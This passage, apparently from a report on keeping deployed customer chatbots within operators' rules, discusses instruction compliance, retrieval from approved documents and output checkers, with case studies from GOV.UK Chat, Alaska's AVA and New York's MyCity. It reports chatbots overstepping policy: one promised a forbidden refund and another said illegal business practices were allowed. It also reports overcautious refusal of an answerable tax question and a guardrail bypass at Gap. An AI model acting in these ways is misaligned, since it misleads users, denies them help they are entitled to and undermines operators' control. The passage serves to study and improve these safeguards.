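One of OpenRouter's examples closely resembles the case of the passenger on the promotional fare. A simulated customer wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. The policy forbids this, but GPT-4o mini looked up the booking, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund. In another run, it refused the same request and cited the 24-hour rule.

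The hardest version involves a bank with 698 policy documents, and an average task needs information from about 19 of them. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent of these tasks, compared with 25.5 percent for the best model when the test came out in March 2026. Later models do better, and Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3 percent. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty, because the models tested at launch completed no more than about 40 percent of the tasks even when researchers gave them the relevant documents.

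### From replies to conversations

Suppose the airline's assistant follows its instructions in 99.5 percent of replies, which would be a good result on any of these tests. If a conversation has eight replies and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.995^8\approx 0.039$$

That is about 3,900 in every 100,000 conversations. To bring the number down to 100, the assistant could break its instructions in only one in every 8,000 replies.

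However, breaches aren't independent. Every passenger gets the same model and system prompt, so a badly worded rule affects everyone who asks the same question. Within a conversation, a reply that breaks a rule stays in the model's input, and later replies tend to repeat the breach.

Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are about promotional fares, that half of the assistant's replies in those conversations break the rules, and that it always complies in the rest. Compliance is still 99.5 percent overall, but $1-0.5^8$, or 99.6 percent, of the 1,000 conversations about promotional fares contain at least one breach. The airline now has about 1,000 bad conversations instead of 3,900, with an average of about four breaches in each.

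Because the breaches are clustered, one better sentence in the system prompt might remove nearly all of them. But clustering also makes them easier to miss, since a tester who tries 500 conversations without mentioning promotional fares will find none. If a screenshot of a bad reply then spreads online, thousands of people may ask that question on the same day.

In Sierra's bank test, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 37.4 percent. If it had the same chance on every task, it would complete a task four times out of four with a probability of $0.374^4$, or 2.0 percent. It did so on 20.6 percent of the tasks, so some tasks are reliably easy for it and others must be much harder than the average suggests. Chance still plays a part, as the two runs of GPT-4o mini show. An operator therefore has to test many different questions and ask each one several times.

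### Gap's chatbot

In December 2025 the new assistant on the clothing retailer Gap's website, which ran on Sierra's software, publicly failed to keep to its permitted topics. According to The Information, it answered questions about sex toys, "intimacy products" and Nazi Germany, all of which were off limits. Sierra apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor". EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* adds that this happened fairly soon after the launch.

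Sacra's *Sierra Jailbreak Exposes Guardrail Failures* reports Sierra's explanation that someone had targeted more than a dozen of its customers' assistants, and that its abuse detection stopped the attempts everywhere except at Gap, where the guardrails had a configuration error. In *The Gap incident*, Chai disputes that it took any skill and writes that users simply asked off-topic questions. She works in marketing for another vendor, so both accounts come from interested parties. "Guardrails" can also mean instructions, separate checks or both, so the case is poor evidence of how well models follow a system prompt. It is better evidence that failures can cluster in one deployment. If Sierra is right, one bad setting removed the limit for every visitor to Gap's assistant, while the same software kept the other customers' assistants within their limits.

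Reporters at The Information then tried other companies' assistants with ordinary questions. The assistant on the website of Glean, a workplace search company, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of 20, and also took requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The assistant of AutoRabit, which makes developer tools, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose.

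Those replies may not have broken any instruction. Wallace and colleagues wanted a model to treat an unrelated question as a conflict, so that a car dealer's assistant would not explain an equation from fluid mechanics. Under the formula in *IH-Challenge*, an unrelated question conflicts with the operator's instructions only if the operator has limited the topics. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has the model lean towards helping with a task that the operator's prompt neither covers nor excludes, provided that the operator would probably approve. "You are a helpful assistant for our customers" is therefore a weak topic limit. "Answer only questions about our products, and otherwise say that you can't help" leaves much less to the model's judgment.

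### What developers don't let operators do

Instructions give operators only partial control, because developers train models to refuse some of them. Anthropic sets out its rules in its constitution, and OpenAI in its *Model Spec* (2025).

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives operators a lot of room. It compares an operator to an employer whom a new employee trusts, but not unconditionally. Claude should follow a restrictive or unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the operator doesn't give one. In one of the constitution's examples, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would tell customers that this is something they can't discuss. Operators may also give the assistant another name and personality, limit it to certain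 tasks and keep the system prompt confidential. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

An operator may limit how much Claude helps users but may not turn it against them. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It may decline to reveal its system prompt, but it should not claim that there isn't one. It should refuse to deceive users in ways that damage their interests, to pressure them with false urgency or threats, or to help break consumer protection or privacy law at their expense.

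The airline could tell its assistant not to discuss refunds on promotional fares, and the passenger would learn that she has to ask someone else. But the airline could not have the assistant tell her that no refund is available when the law entitles her to one, or that an offer ends tonight when it runs all month.

OpenAI's document ranks a few fixed rules first, followed by the company's own system-level instructions, the operator's instructions and the user's. It gives operators broad latitude, partly on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That theory works better for airlines than for a tax office, whose users can't switch to a competitor. Honesty towards the user is a default that the user can waive but the operator can't.

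The main argument for such limits is that users can't see the system prompt. If an assistant tells a passenger "I can't help with refunds here", she knows she is missing something, but she may not notice if it smoothly changes the subject. She also can't tell an honest operator's assistant from a dishonest one's when both run on the same model, so one operator's lies would give people reason to distrust every assistant built on it.

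Operators can reasonably object that they carry the liability, as Air Canada did, while another company decides which of their lawful messages the assistant will deliver. The decision also depends on a model's guess about whether a business reason is plausible, and that guess may vary between conversations. Telling users about a restriction can also cause problems. Many countries forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her for suspected money laundering. Claude could decline to explain why her payment is frozen, but it should tell her that it can't help with the question, and the bank may think even this reveals too much.

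The objection is strongest for an operator that relies on instructions alone. An operator that needs an exact lawful statement can store it or have code add it, so the model has no chance to refuse, although the developer's terms of use still apply. The limits are also only trained behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.86 for following a higher-ranking instruction when an operator's instruction conflicted with it. Extra training made the model much better at following operators' instructions over users' but did not change that score.

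## Limiting the assistant to approved documents

Sierra's simulated bank has 698 policy documents, and few operators would want to send that much text to a model with every question. Retrieval-augmented generation instead gives the model only the passages relevant to the question. Many operators also use the method to restrict the assistant, since they decide which documents the software searches. But it restricts only what the model reads, so the assistant can still draw on its training and make claims that appear in none of the documents.

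### From web page to answer

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British public services, is an unusually well-documented example. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it on Anthropic's Claude models. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains the design. An official record from its parent department, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, adds figures for the version that members of the public tried in 2025. The software works roughly like this:

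1. It filters the website. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the software leaves out whole types of document, mainly those likely to contain personal data. About 100,000 pages remain.
2. It splits each page at its headings into chunks, about 700,000 in all. Each chunk keeps its headings, so that a paragraph about "the deadline" still shows which deadline it means.
3. An embedding model turns every chunk into a vector, and the software stores the vectors in an index. When an editor publishes or changes a page, the new text goes to the index.
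4. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and finds the chunks closest in meaning. It then reorders them with weights for different types of document, which favour current guidance.
5. The best chunks go into the model's input, along with their headings and a description of the page.
6. The system prompt tells the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance.
7. The model writes an answer and cites the chunks it used, and the user gets links to those pages.

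A second use of the model then checks the draft before the user sees it, a step that the next section covers.

The chunks that the search returns, $d_1,\dots,d_k$, join the system prompt $s$, the user's message $u$ and the reply so far $r$ in determining the probability of the next token $t$:

$$p_\theta(t \mid s, d_1,\dots,d_k, u, r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which store everything the model learned from the rest of the internet. The operator writes $s$ and decides which documents the chunks can come from, but does not change $\theta$.

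### What the model already knows

According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat "specifically requests" that the model ignore its training data. An operator can only ask for this, because no setting turns that knowledge off. The model couldn't fully comply anyway, because it needs its training to recognise that "my nan died" is about a bereavement, or that a fortnight is 14 days. The parameters that let it read one airline's baggage page also hold the baggage rules of many other airlines.

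*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance for users, states that the tool uses only GOV.UK guidance and also warns that it may hallucinate, meaning it may confidently give false information. Both statements are true if "uses" refers to what the software gives the model.

Alaska's court system built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) to help people with probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. AVA was supposed to use only its own documents, but when the team asked it during development where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school. Alaska has no law school, but nearly every other state does, so the answer looks like a reasonable guess from general knowledge. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) that the team had this kind of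 trouble "regardless of the model".

Language models' general knowledge of public services is often wrong. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, asked general-purpose models more than 22,000 synthetic questions and compared their answers with official ones from GOV.UK. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A public body's assistant may make similar errors whenever its model relies on what it learned in training.

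### When the search misses the right passage

Suppose a passenger writes, "My gran passed away on Tuesday, is there anything you can do on the price?" The airline's rule is on a page headed "Compassionate travel". A search by meaning will probably find it, but chunks about discounts and price promises may score higher. If the software sends the model only the top five chunks and the right one ranks sixth, the model has to answer without the rule.

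Sending twenty chunks would make this rarer, but it also gives the model more text to mix up.

Splitting documents into chunks also causes some misses. When a rule is at the end of one chunk and its exception is at the start of the next, the search may return only the rule. The reply will then be wrong even though it is grounded in the text the model received.

The cost of a failed search depends heavily on what the model does next. Suppose the airline's search finds the right passage for 95 percent of questions, and the model answers 97 percent of those correctly. When the search fails, the model admits it has no answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise guesses wrong. The share of wrong answers is then

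$$0.95 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.0485$$

At 10,000 questions a day, that is 485 wrong answers, 200 of them from the 500 questions where the search failed. If the airline could get the model to decline to answer 90 percent of those 500 questions, the 200 wrong answers would fall to 50 without any improvement in the search.

### When training knowledge overrides the document

A model may repeat what it learned in training even when the right passage is in its input. If the airline allows 20 kg of checked baggage but most airlines in the training text allow 23, the model would give "23" a high probability without the passage, and adding the passage may not lower it enough.

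*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on passages in which a fact such as a drug dose had been altered. The models adopted the false figure more than 60 percent of the time, even when they would have answered correctly without the passage. That is alarming if the document is wrong, but an operator that wants the assistant to follow its documents has to worry about the cases in which the models did not. Models were less likely to follow the passage when the altered figure was further from the truth or when they were more confident in their own answer.

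An assistant is therefore more likely to misstate an airline's rule when that rule differs from other airlines' rules. For example, a model might replace a refund deadline of 400 days with a more common figure. Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones may follow documents more closely, especially when told to. Still, the risk is greatest for the rules that passengers are least likely to know already.

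### Blended passages and dropped exceptions

A model can combine two accurate passages into a false answer. Suppose the search returns one passage that gives standard-fare passengers 90 days to request a refund, and another on the airline's refunds of airport taxes for promotional fares. The model writes, "On a promotional fare, you have 90 days to request your refund." Each part of that sentence comes from a genuine page that the answer links to, but neither page supports the combined claim.

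Something similar may have happened at GOV.UK Chat. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which provides tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested it in May 2026 with common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. Gifts to a husband, wife or civil partner are usually exempt, and the model may have applied that exemption to a sister. LITRG did not trace the cause, and outsiders cannot tell whether the error came from a blended passage or a failed search.

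Dropped exceptions are harder to notice because everything in the answer is true. LITRG also asked the chatbot, as a pensioner with a £33,000 pension, whether the winter fuel payment, a government contribution to heating bills, had to be paid back. The chatbot began with a plain no. But repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, and a pensioner may also have income from rent or savings interest. The answer later suggested checking against the threshold, but some readers may have stopped before that point.

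The consumer organisation Which? found more omissions when it asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The answer gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that a landlord has to choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, so a landlord could easily claim both and underpay. It also left out that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense.

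An answer that omits something in the source passages still passes a grounding test if the passages support every sentence in it. To catch the omission, someone has to check the passages for anything the answer left out.

### Conflicting and outdated documents

If the airline's refund page gives 90 days and an old PDF on the same site gives 60, a reply with either figure is grounded. The model cannot reliably determine which figure is the airline's actual policy. It may use the chunk that ranked higher, or its answer may vary from day to day. An operator can remove the PDF, attach dates to the chunks or rank certain documents above others, as GDS does. All of these require somebody to know about the conflict, and an organisation that indexes thousands of pages may never have compared them.

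Law is a hard case because legal databases rightly keep decisions that are no longer good law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which searched legal databases before answering, on more than 200 questions. One tool stated the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The test came from a real decision, and a link to that decision would have worked. The tools hallucinated, meaning they gave a false answer or cited a source that did not support it, in 17 to 33 percent of cases. The vendors have since changed their models, so these figures are out of date, but even a better model would be searching an index that includes overruled decisions.

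GOV.UK's automatic updates keep the chatbot as current as the website. They cannot help with a page that nobody has corrected.

### Guessing instead of declining

In May 2026 a law firm complained to Atlassian, the software company that supplied its website's assistant. The firm had set the assistant to rely only on the firm's own knowledge base. Johnson (2026) wrote in *How do I disable suggestions and guesses* that when visitors asked about something the knowledge base didn't cover, the assistant would "regularly invent answers" that read like intelligent legal advice. It also kept offering to look into other matters, almost always ones it couldn't help with.

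Atlassian's staff replied that the assistant was designed not to guess and that they did not see this behaviour in their own use, and they asked for access to the firm's setup. One complaint is weak evidence of how common the problem is, and the cause may have been a setting. The exchange does show that the customer took "grounded" as a guarantee when the vendor meant it as a design goal.

The model is most likely to guess when the search returns text that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. Suppose a visitor asks how long she has to contest a will, and the firm's pages cover only how to make one. The model gets five chunks about wills, and because its training favours helpful replies, it may guess at a deadline. An empty search result is much easier to handle, because ordinary code can send the no-match message without involving the model.

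If GOV.UK has only part of an answer, GDS allows the chatbot to give that part and point to the nearest guidance. This is more useful than an apology, but the model has to detect where the guidance stops.

### How often models stay within the text

Two public tests measure whether models keep to a document they have been given. Their scores differ widely because the tests define errors differently.

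Google's FACTS Grounding test gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The subjects include finance, medicine, law and retail. Judging models first reject replies that don't adequately address the request, then check whether the document supports the remaining replies (Google DeepMind, 2024). The original version had 1,719 tasks and averaged the verdicts of three judging models. The current version keeps the tasks but uses better judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported scores for 15 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2 percent of the time.

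The software company Vectara instead asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles, using only the text and without inferring anything. Each summary may be at most a fifth as long as its article. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The results below date from late 2025.

| | FACTS Grounding | Vectara |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Long answer to a request about a document | Short summary of an article |
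| What fails | A reply that misses the request, or that the document doesn't fully support | A summary that scores below 0.5 |
| Refusals | A reply must fulfil the request to pass | Left out of the error rate and reported separately |
| Best result | 74.2% passed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3.3% failed (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% passed | More than 10% failed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% passed | 13.6% failed |

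Much of the gap probably comes from answer length. A FACTS answer fails if a single claim lacks support. If an answer makes 20 claims and the document supports each one 98.5 percent of the time, only $0.985^{20}$, or 74 percent, of such answers pass. A two-sentence reply about a refund deadline contains far fewer claims that could be unsupported.

Leaving out refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is, since it may refuse the hardest articles. Vectara therefore publishes each model's answer rate as well, and its launch ranking included only models that answered at least 95 percent of the time. Error rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for detecting and correcting such errors. But *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by researchers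 at Vectara and three universities, likewise reports that models given a document still frequently add unsupported claims or contradict it.

A model that answers more factual questions correctly from memory isn't always better at keeping to its documents. Cheng and colleagues tested both abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent on questions answered from memory, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2 percent. On grounding, the older model scored higher, with 74.2 percent to the newer model's 69.0. GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent on grounding, and its successor, GPT-5.1, scored 50.0. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the current ones may well do better, but an operator still can't assume that an upgrade will improve grounding.

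Neither test measures how many answers are false. A strict check fails both "Ask at the airport desk, which is usually quicker by phone", which is nonsense, and "Toronto is in Canada", which is true and harmless, if the document mentions neither. An airline that restricts its assistant's sources for legal reasons may want to count both as failures, but one that cares only about accuracy should count them separately.

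The tests also give the model the right document, so they leave out any errors a search would add. However, most customer questions are easier than summarising a technical manual. An airline gets a better estimate by running its own questions three ways: with the normal search, with the right passage supplied by hand, and with that passage removed from the index. If accuracy is 90 percent with the normal search and 97 percent with the passage supplied, the search accounts for about seven points of error. The run without the passage measures how often the model guesses.

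### GOV.UK Chat

GDS built its first prototype in July 2023 and judged every later change against six criteria:

| Criterion | What GDS asks of the answers |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | They strictly follow the GOV.UK content that the search found |
| Relevance and answer rate | They address the question, and out-of-scope questions get suitable handling |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK |
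| Factual completeness | They include all necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | They avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government |

GDS accepted a change only if it improved at least one criterion without making any other worse. It also ruled out fixes for single questions, because the guidance is too large to correct answers one at a time. An airline with only 300 common questions could write a fixed answer for each one its assistant keeps getting wrong.

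Two public pilots followed. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and in a four-week trial inside the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark to 90 percent. The chatbot's source was GOV.UK throughout, so limiting the sources had left at least 14 percentage points of avoidable error. Better models, better search and clearer instructions were among the changes that reduced it.

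Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. They often marked an answer inaccurate because it addressed only part of the question. The 10 percent is therefore not a rate of false statements, although the winter fuel answer shows that an incomplete reply can mislead someone just as badly.

GOV.UK Chat answered 88 percent of in-scope questions. If the 90 percent accuracy figure covers only the answers it gave, about 79 percent of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so the Government Digital Service let the chatbot ask what they meant.

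Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS put accuracy first and chose slower, more capable models, although satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster replies. Showing each answer as the model writes it would make the wait feel shorter, but GDS would have to redesign some of its output checks. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73 percent found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. GDS analysed only 45 responses in the app study, so those percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people.

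The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and its performance matched that of the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

Outside testers have been less impressed with the chatbot's answers on tax. LITRG praised a full and correct answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but its overall impression, from a much smaller set of questions, was of accuracy below 90 percent. When Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot refused repeatedly, once because its draft might be "unclear or misleading" or amount to professional advice. Rewording the question didn't help. GOV.UK itself covers some ways to reduce inheritance tax, so a limit meant to stop advice had also blocked information.

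Some questions fail because GDS left the relevant documents out of the collection. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that GOV.UK Chat draws on general guidance but not on the manuals that HMRC, the tax authority, writes for its own staff. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the accountants' body ICAEW, warns that this may make the chatbot unsuitable for complex questions. Adding the manuals would fill gaps, but it would also bring in thousands of pages full of exceptions, in language that few members of the public use. The chatbot would then probably miss relevant passages and blend separate rules more often.

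### Alaska's AVA

The AVA project took more than 15 months instead of the planned three, even though AVA covers only one subject in one state, which should make it easier to control. LawDroid, a lawyer's company, built it for the Alaska Court System with a grant from the National Center for State Courts. Thomson Reuters describes it as a form of retrieval-augmented generation over the court's existing material.

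The team wrote 91 test questions about probate, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. People had to read every answer because a wrong one could cost a family money. This took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions according to NBC News, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The shorter list included questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that many people would ask. Between rounds, LawDroid adjusted AVA so that its answers came closer to the approved content.

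A short list like that is good for catching old mistakes after a change of model, but it gives little evidence about new ones. If AVA answered 5 percent of all questions wrongly and the 16 were a random sample, it would get all 16 right 44 percent of the time. Repeated tuning against the same questions makes a perfect score even more likely.

The court also lowered its aims. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, had wanted the chatbot to listen to someone's situation and explain what applies, as the staff of the court's self-help centre do. She told NBC News that the team was no longer confident a chatbot could do this, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. Her standard had been 100 percent accuracy. Early versions also offered condolences, which the team corrected after test users said they were tired of hearing them.

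AVA, the Alaska Court System's virtual assistant, opened to the public in January 2026. *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes it as a source of legal information about Alaskan probate, taken only from the court's webpages. It does not give legal advice, review documents or tell people what to do in their case. The page warns that AVA may make mistakes and asks users to check the linked pages. It gives no accuracy figure, but says outside organisations may audit the answers and publish a report. Until then, the public information about AVA's reliability is mostly about problems that occurred before launch.

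### New York's MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY asked it ordinary questions, and it told them that some illegal practices were allowed. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the chatbot said businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. City law has required shops to accept cash since 2020, and with rare exceptions landlords may not reject voucher holders.

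Nobody outside the project knows which step failed. The model may have answered the cash question from general knowledge, since shops in much of the United States may refuse cash. Or the search may have missed the right page, or the collection may never have contained it. The reporters did find that answers varied. A lawyer asked whether tenants could withhold rent over repairs and got a flat no, while reporters twice sent the same words and got very different replies. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the chatbot as they tested it.

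Weeks before the reporting, New York's small-business commissioner had said of the Air Canada case during a panel, "That can't happen to government." Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said the city would find and fix the problems. His chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that was unreliable at first and improved. This defence has some merit, because GOV.UK Chat also improved a great deal between its first benchmark and its launch. But GDS made those improvements during pilots with a limited number of users, while New York was testing its chatbot on business owners who had to comply with the law.

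The city posted stronger warnings, including one against using the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it said yes. The warning was on the web page, but apparently nobody had added it to the model's input.

Later the city improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and announced that he would close it to save money. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026), building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the city had taken it down by 4 February. The closure resulted from a budget dispute, not a new test, so it isn't evidence of how accurate the chatbot was by then.

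### Comparing the three

| | GOV.UK Chat | AVA | MyCity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved documents | About 80,000 to 100,000 GOV.UK pages | The court's probate pages | More than 2,000 city pages |
| Model | Claude | Several tried, including OpenAI's | Microsoft's AI service |
| Main evidence | The operator's review of pilot answers, and small outside tests | The team's accounts of development | Reporters' questions in 2024 |
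| Best-known error | No capital gains tax on a house given to a sister | A law school in Alaska | Businesses may take workers' tips |
| Status | In the GOV.UK app since March 2026 | Public since January 2026 | Closed by February 2026 |

The evidence doesn't show whether Britain got better results than New York because of its team or its tools. GOV.UK Chat launched about two years after the MyCity tests, and models improved in that time. The tests also chose questions differently. GDS assessed answers to whatever pilot users happened to ask, while the reporters looked for answers that would matter if they were wrong. Alaska's team deliberately kept questions that AVA had already failed. Two equally reliable assistants could therefore produce a 90 percent score in one test and a handful of terrible answers in another, though these assistants probably weren't equally reliable.

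The three cases show that a small, official collection of documents is not enough to keep an assistant accurate. AVA had the narrowest subject, and it still referred to a law school that doesn't exist.

All three operators told users to check the answers against the linked pages. A link to the correct page may well excuse a tax authority, although it did not excuse Air Canada. Which? explains that HMRC is bound by its wrong advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. The woman who gives her sister a house would still owe the tax, and because GOV.UK Chat repeatedly tells people to check its answers, Which? thinks a wrong answer is unlikely to get a fine or penalty overturned.

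## Checking replies before users see them

An assistant limited to approved documents still drafts some replies that the documents don't support. Many operators therefore add an output check, which may be a small classifier, a second language model, a logic program or a member of staff. All of these checks miss some bad replies and stop some good ones, and they can easily stop more good replies than bad ones.

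### NeMo Guardrails, an early design

In 2023 the chipmaker Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit that runs between the user and the model. The operator writes short scripts, such as one that answers any political question with a polite refusal (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023). A model labels each incoming message by its meaning. If the label matches a script, the script sets the next step. Otherwise, the model chooses one.

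The toolkit also has several checks on the draft reply. The fact check prompts a model to answer yes or no to whether the retrieved passage supports the draft. For questions without a passage, a consistency check has the model answer several times and tests whether the answers disagree, because invented facts tend to vary. A moderation check tests whether the draft is legal, ethical and harmless. If a draft fails, the operator can send a default text instead.

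The fact check was right 80 percent of the time on a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers.

Newer systems make more specific checks. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of the operator's rules with each request and gives a separate verdict on each rule. To save time, it writes out its reasoning only for the rules it predicts will be hard to judge. Other systems return the reason a draft failed so that a model can correct the draft.

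### Classifiers for topics and wording

A topic classifier sorts draft replies into categories, as an intent classifier does with questions, and the software blocks a draft that probably belongs to a banned category, such as abuse or legal advice. Wording checks look for banned terms, but synonyms get past them, as they do with a list of forbidden words during generation.

These checks are fast and take little compute, but a general-purpose classifier has no information about an airline's rules, so it can't check whether a sentence like "You can ask for a refund up to 90 days after travel" is true.

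For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at the testing firm Giskard collected 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had embarrassed or harmed its operator, and wrote a corrected version of each. They then ran ten moderation systems and three general language models acting as moderators on both sets. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Failures caught, of 68 | False alarms, of 68 |
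|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The paper reports different false-positive rates because it divides the false alarms by the number of flagged conversations, not by the 68 good conversations.

The general models did best, but their prompt listed ten kinds of failure that the researchers had drawn from these same incidents. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a moderation system can't detect without the facts. All of these products may have changed since.

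### Checking a refund reply claim by claim

To check facts, the software has to compare the draft with the approved passages. Suppose the airline's page reads: "Refund requests must be received within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. We may refund the booking fee if we cancel your flight more than 14 days before departure, except on promotional fares." The assistant drafts this reply:

"Your request must reach us within 90 days of your ticket's issue date. Because we cancelled your flight more than 14 days ahead, we will refund the booking fee. The money usually arrives within a week."

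A model splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own. The software finds the passages closest to each claim, and a model decides whether they support it.

| Claim | What the evidence says | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The request must arrive within 90 days of the issue date | The same | Yes |
| The airline cancelled more than 14 days ahead | Only the booking record can show this | Only if the checker gets the record |
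| The airline will refund the booking fee | It "may" refund the fee | No |
| The money usually arrives within a week | Nothing | No |

A reply fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. This test catches the promise of a refund but, like other grounding tests, it doesn't catch the missing exception for promotional fares. To find that, the software has to check whether the reply includes each condition in the passage.

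Splitting a reply into claims and checking each one also makes a false alarm more likely. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a small checker that caught 77.7 percent of unsupported claims and passed 90.7 percent of supported ones on RAGTruth, a widely used collection of answers labelled by people. If its mistakes were independent, a reply with four supported claims would pass $0.907^4$, or 68 percent, of the time.

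### A second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that checks the draft against the evidence or the operator's rules. It needs no special training, and the operator can change the rules by editing its prompt.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested a judge built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. On RAGTruth it caught 86 percent of the bad answers, but only 48 percent of the answers it flagged were bad. On a new collection with longer documents, it caught 82 percent, and 60 percent of the flagged answers were bad. All the detectors in the second test did much worse on documents longer than 5,000 characters.

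The same researchers show why an operator should ask what kind of errors a vendor used in its tests. A detector they trained was right 99.6 percent of the time on a collection in which a model had been told to write wrong answers, but 73 percent of the time on the new collection, where the errors had occurred naturally. *PARALLAX* (2026) likewise attributes some detectors' high scores to how the benchmark was built.

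Judging a reply against a long policy is harder still. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of a set of written rules a conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right ones in 54.0 percent of cases, which is about 96 percent accuracy per rule if its mistakes were independent. The figure fell to 35.3 percent when exceptions and conditions were added, and to 12.9 percent when the rules were rewritten in invented terminology. An operator that only wants to know whether a reply breaks any rule doesn't need the model to name every broken one. But models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, when the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply, and that kind of error would matter to an airline.

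Asking about one rule at a time, with the related rules already gathered, improved the results. In the test with exceptions, GPT-5.5 then found the exact set in 51.5 percent of cases, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a smaller model made for checking, rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. This method takes many more calls to the model. *LPG* (2026) describes a similar choice between speed and accuracy. Reordering the rules alone changed a fast checker's accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points, while checkers that reason step by step took more than ten times as long.

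### Translating policy into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a check that uses language models only to read, and formal logic to decide. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how these Automated Reasoning checks work:

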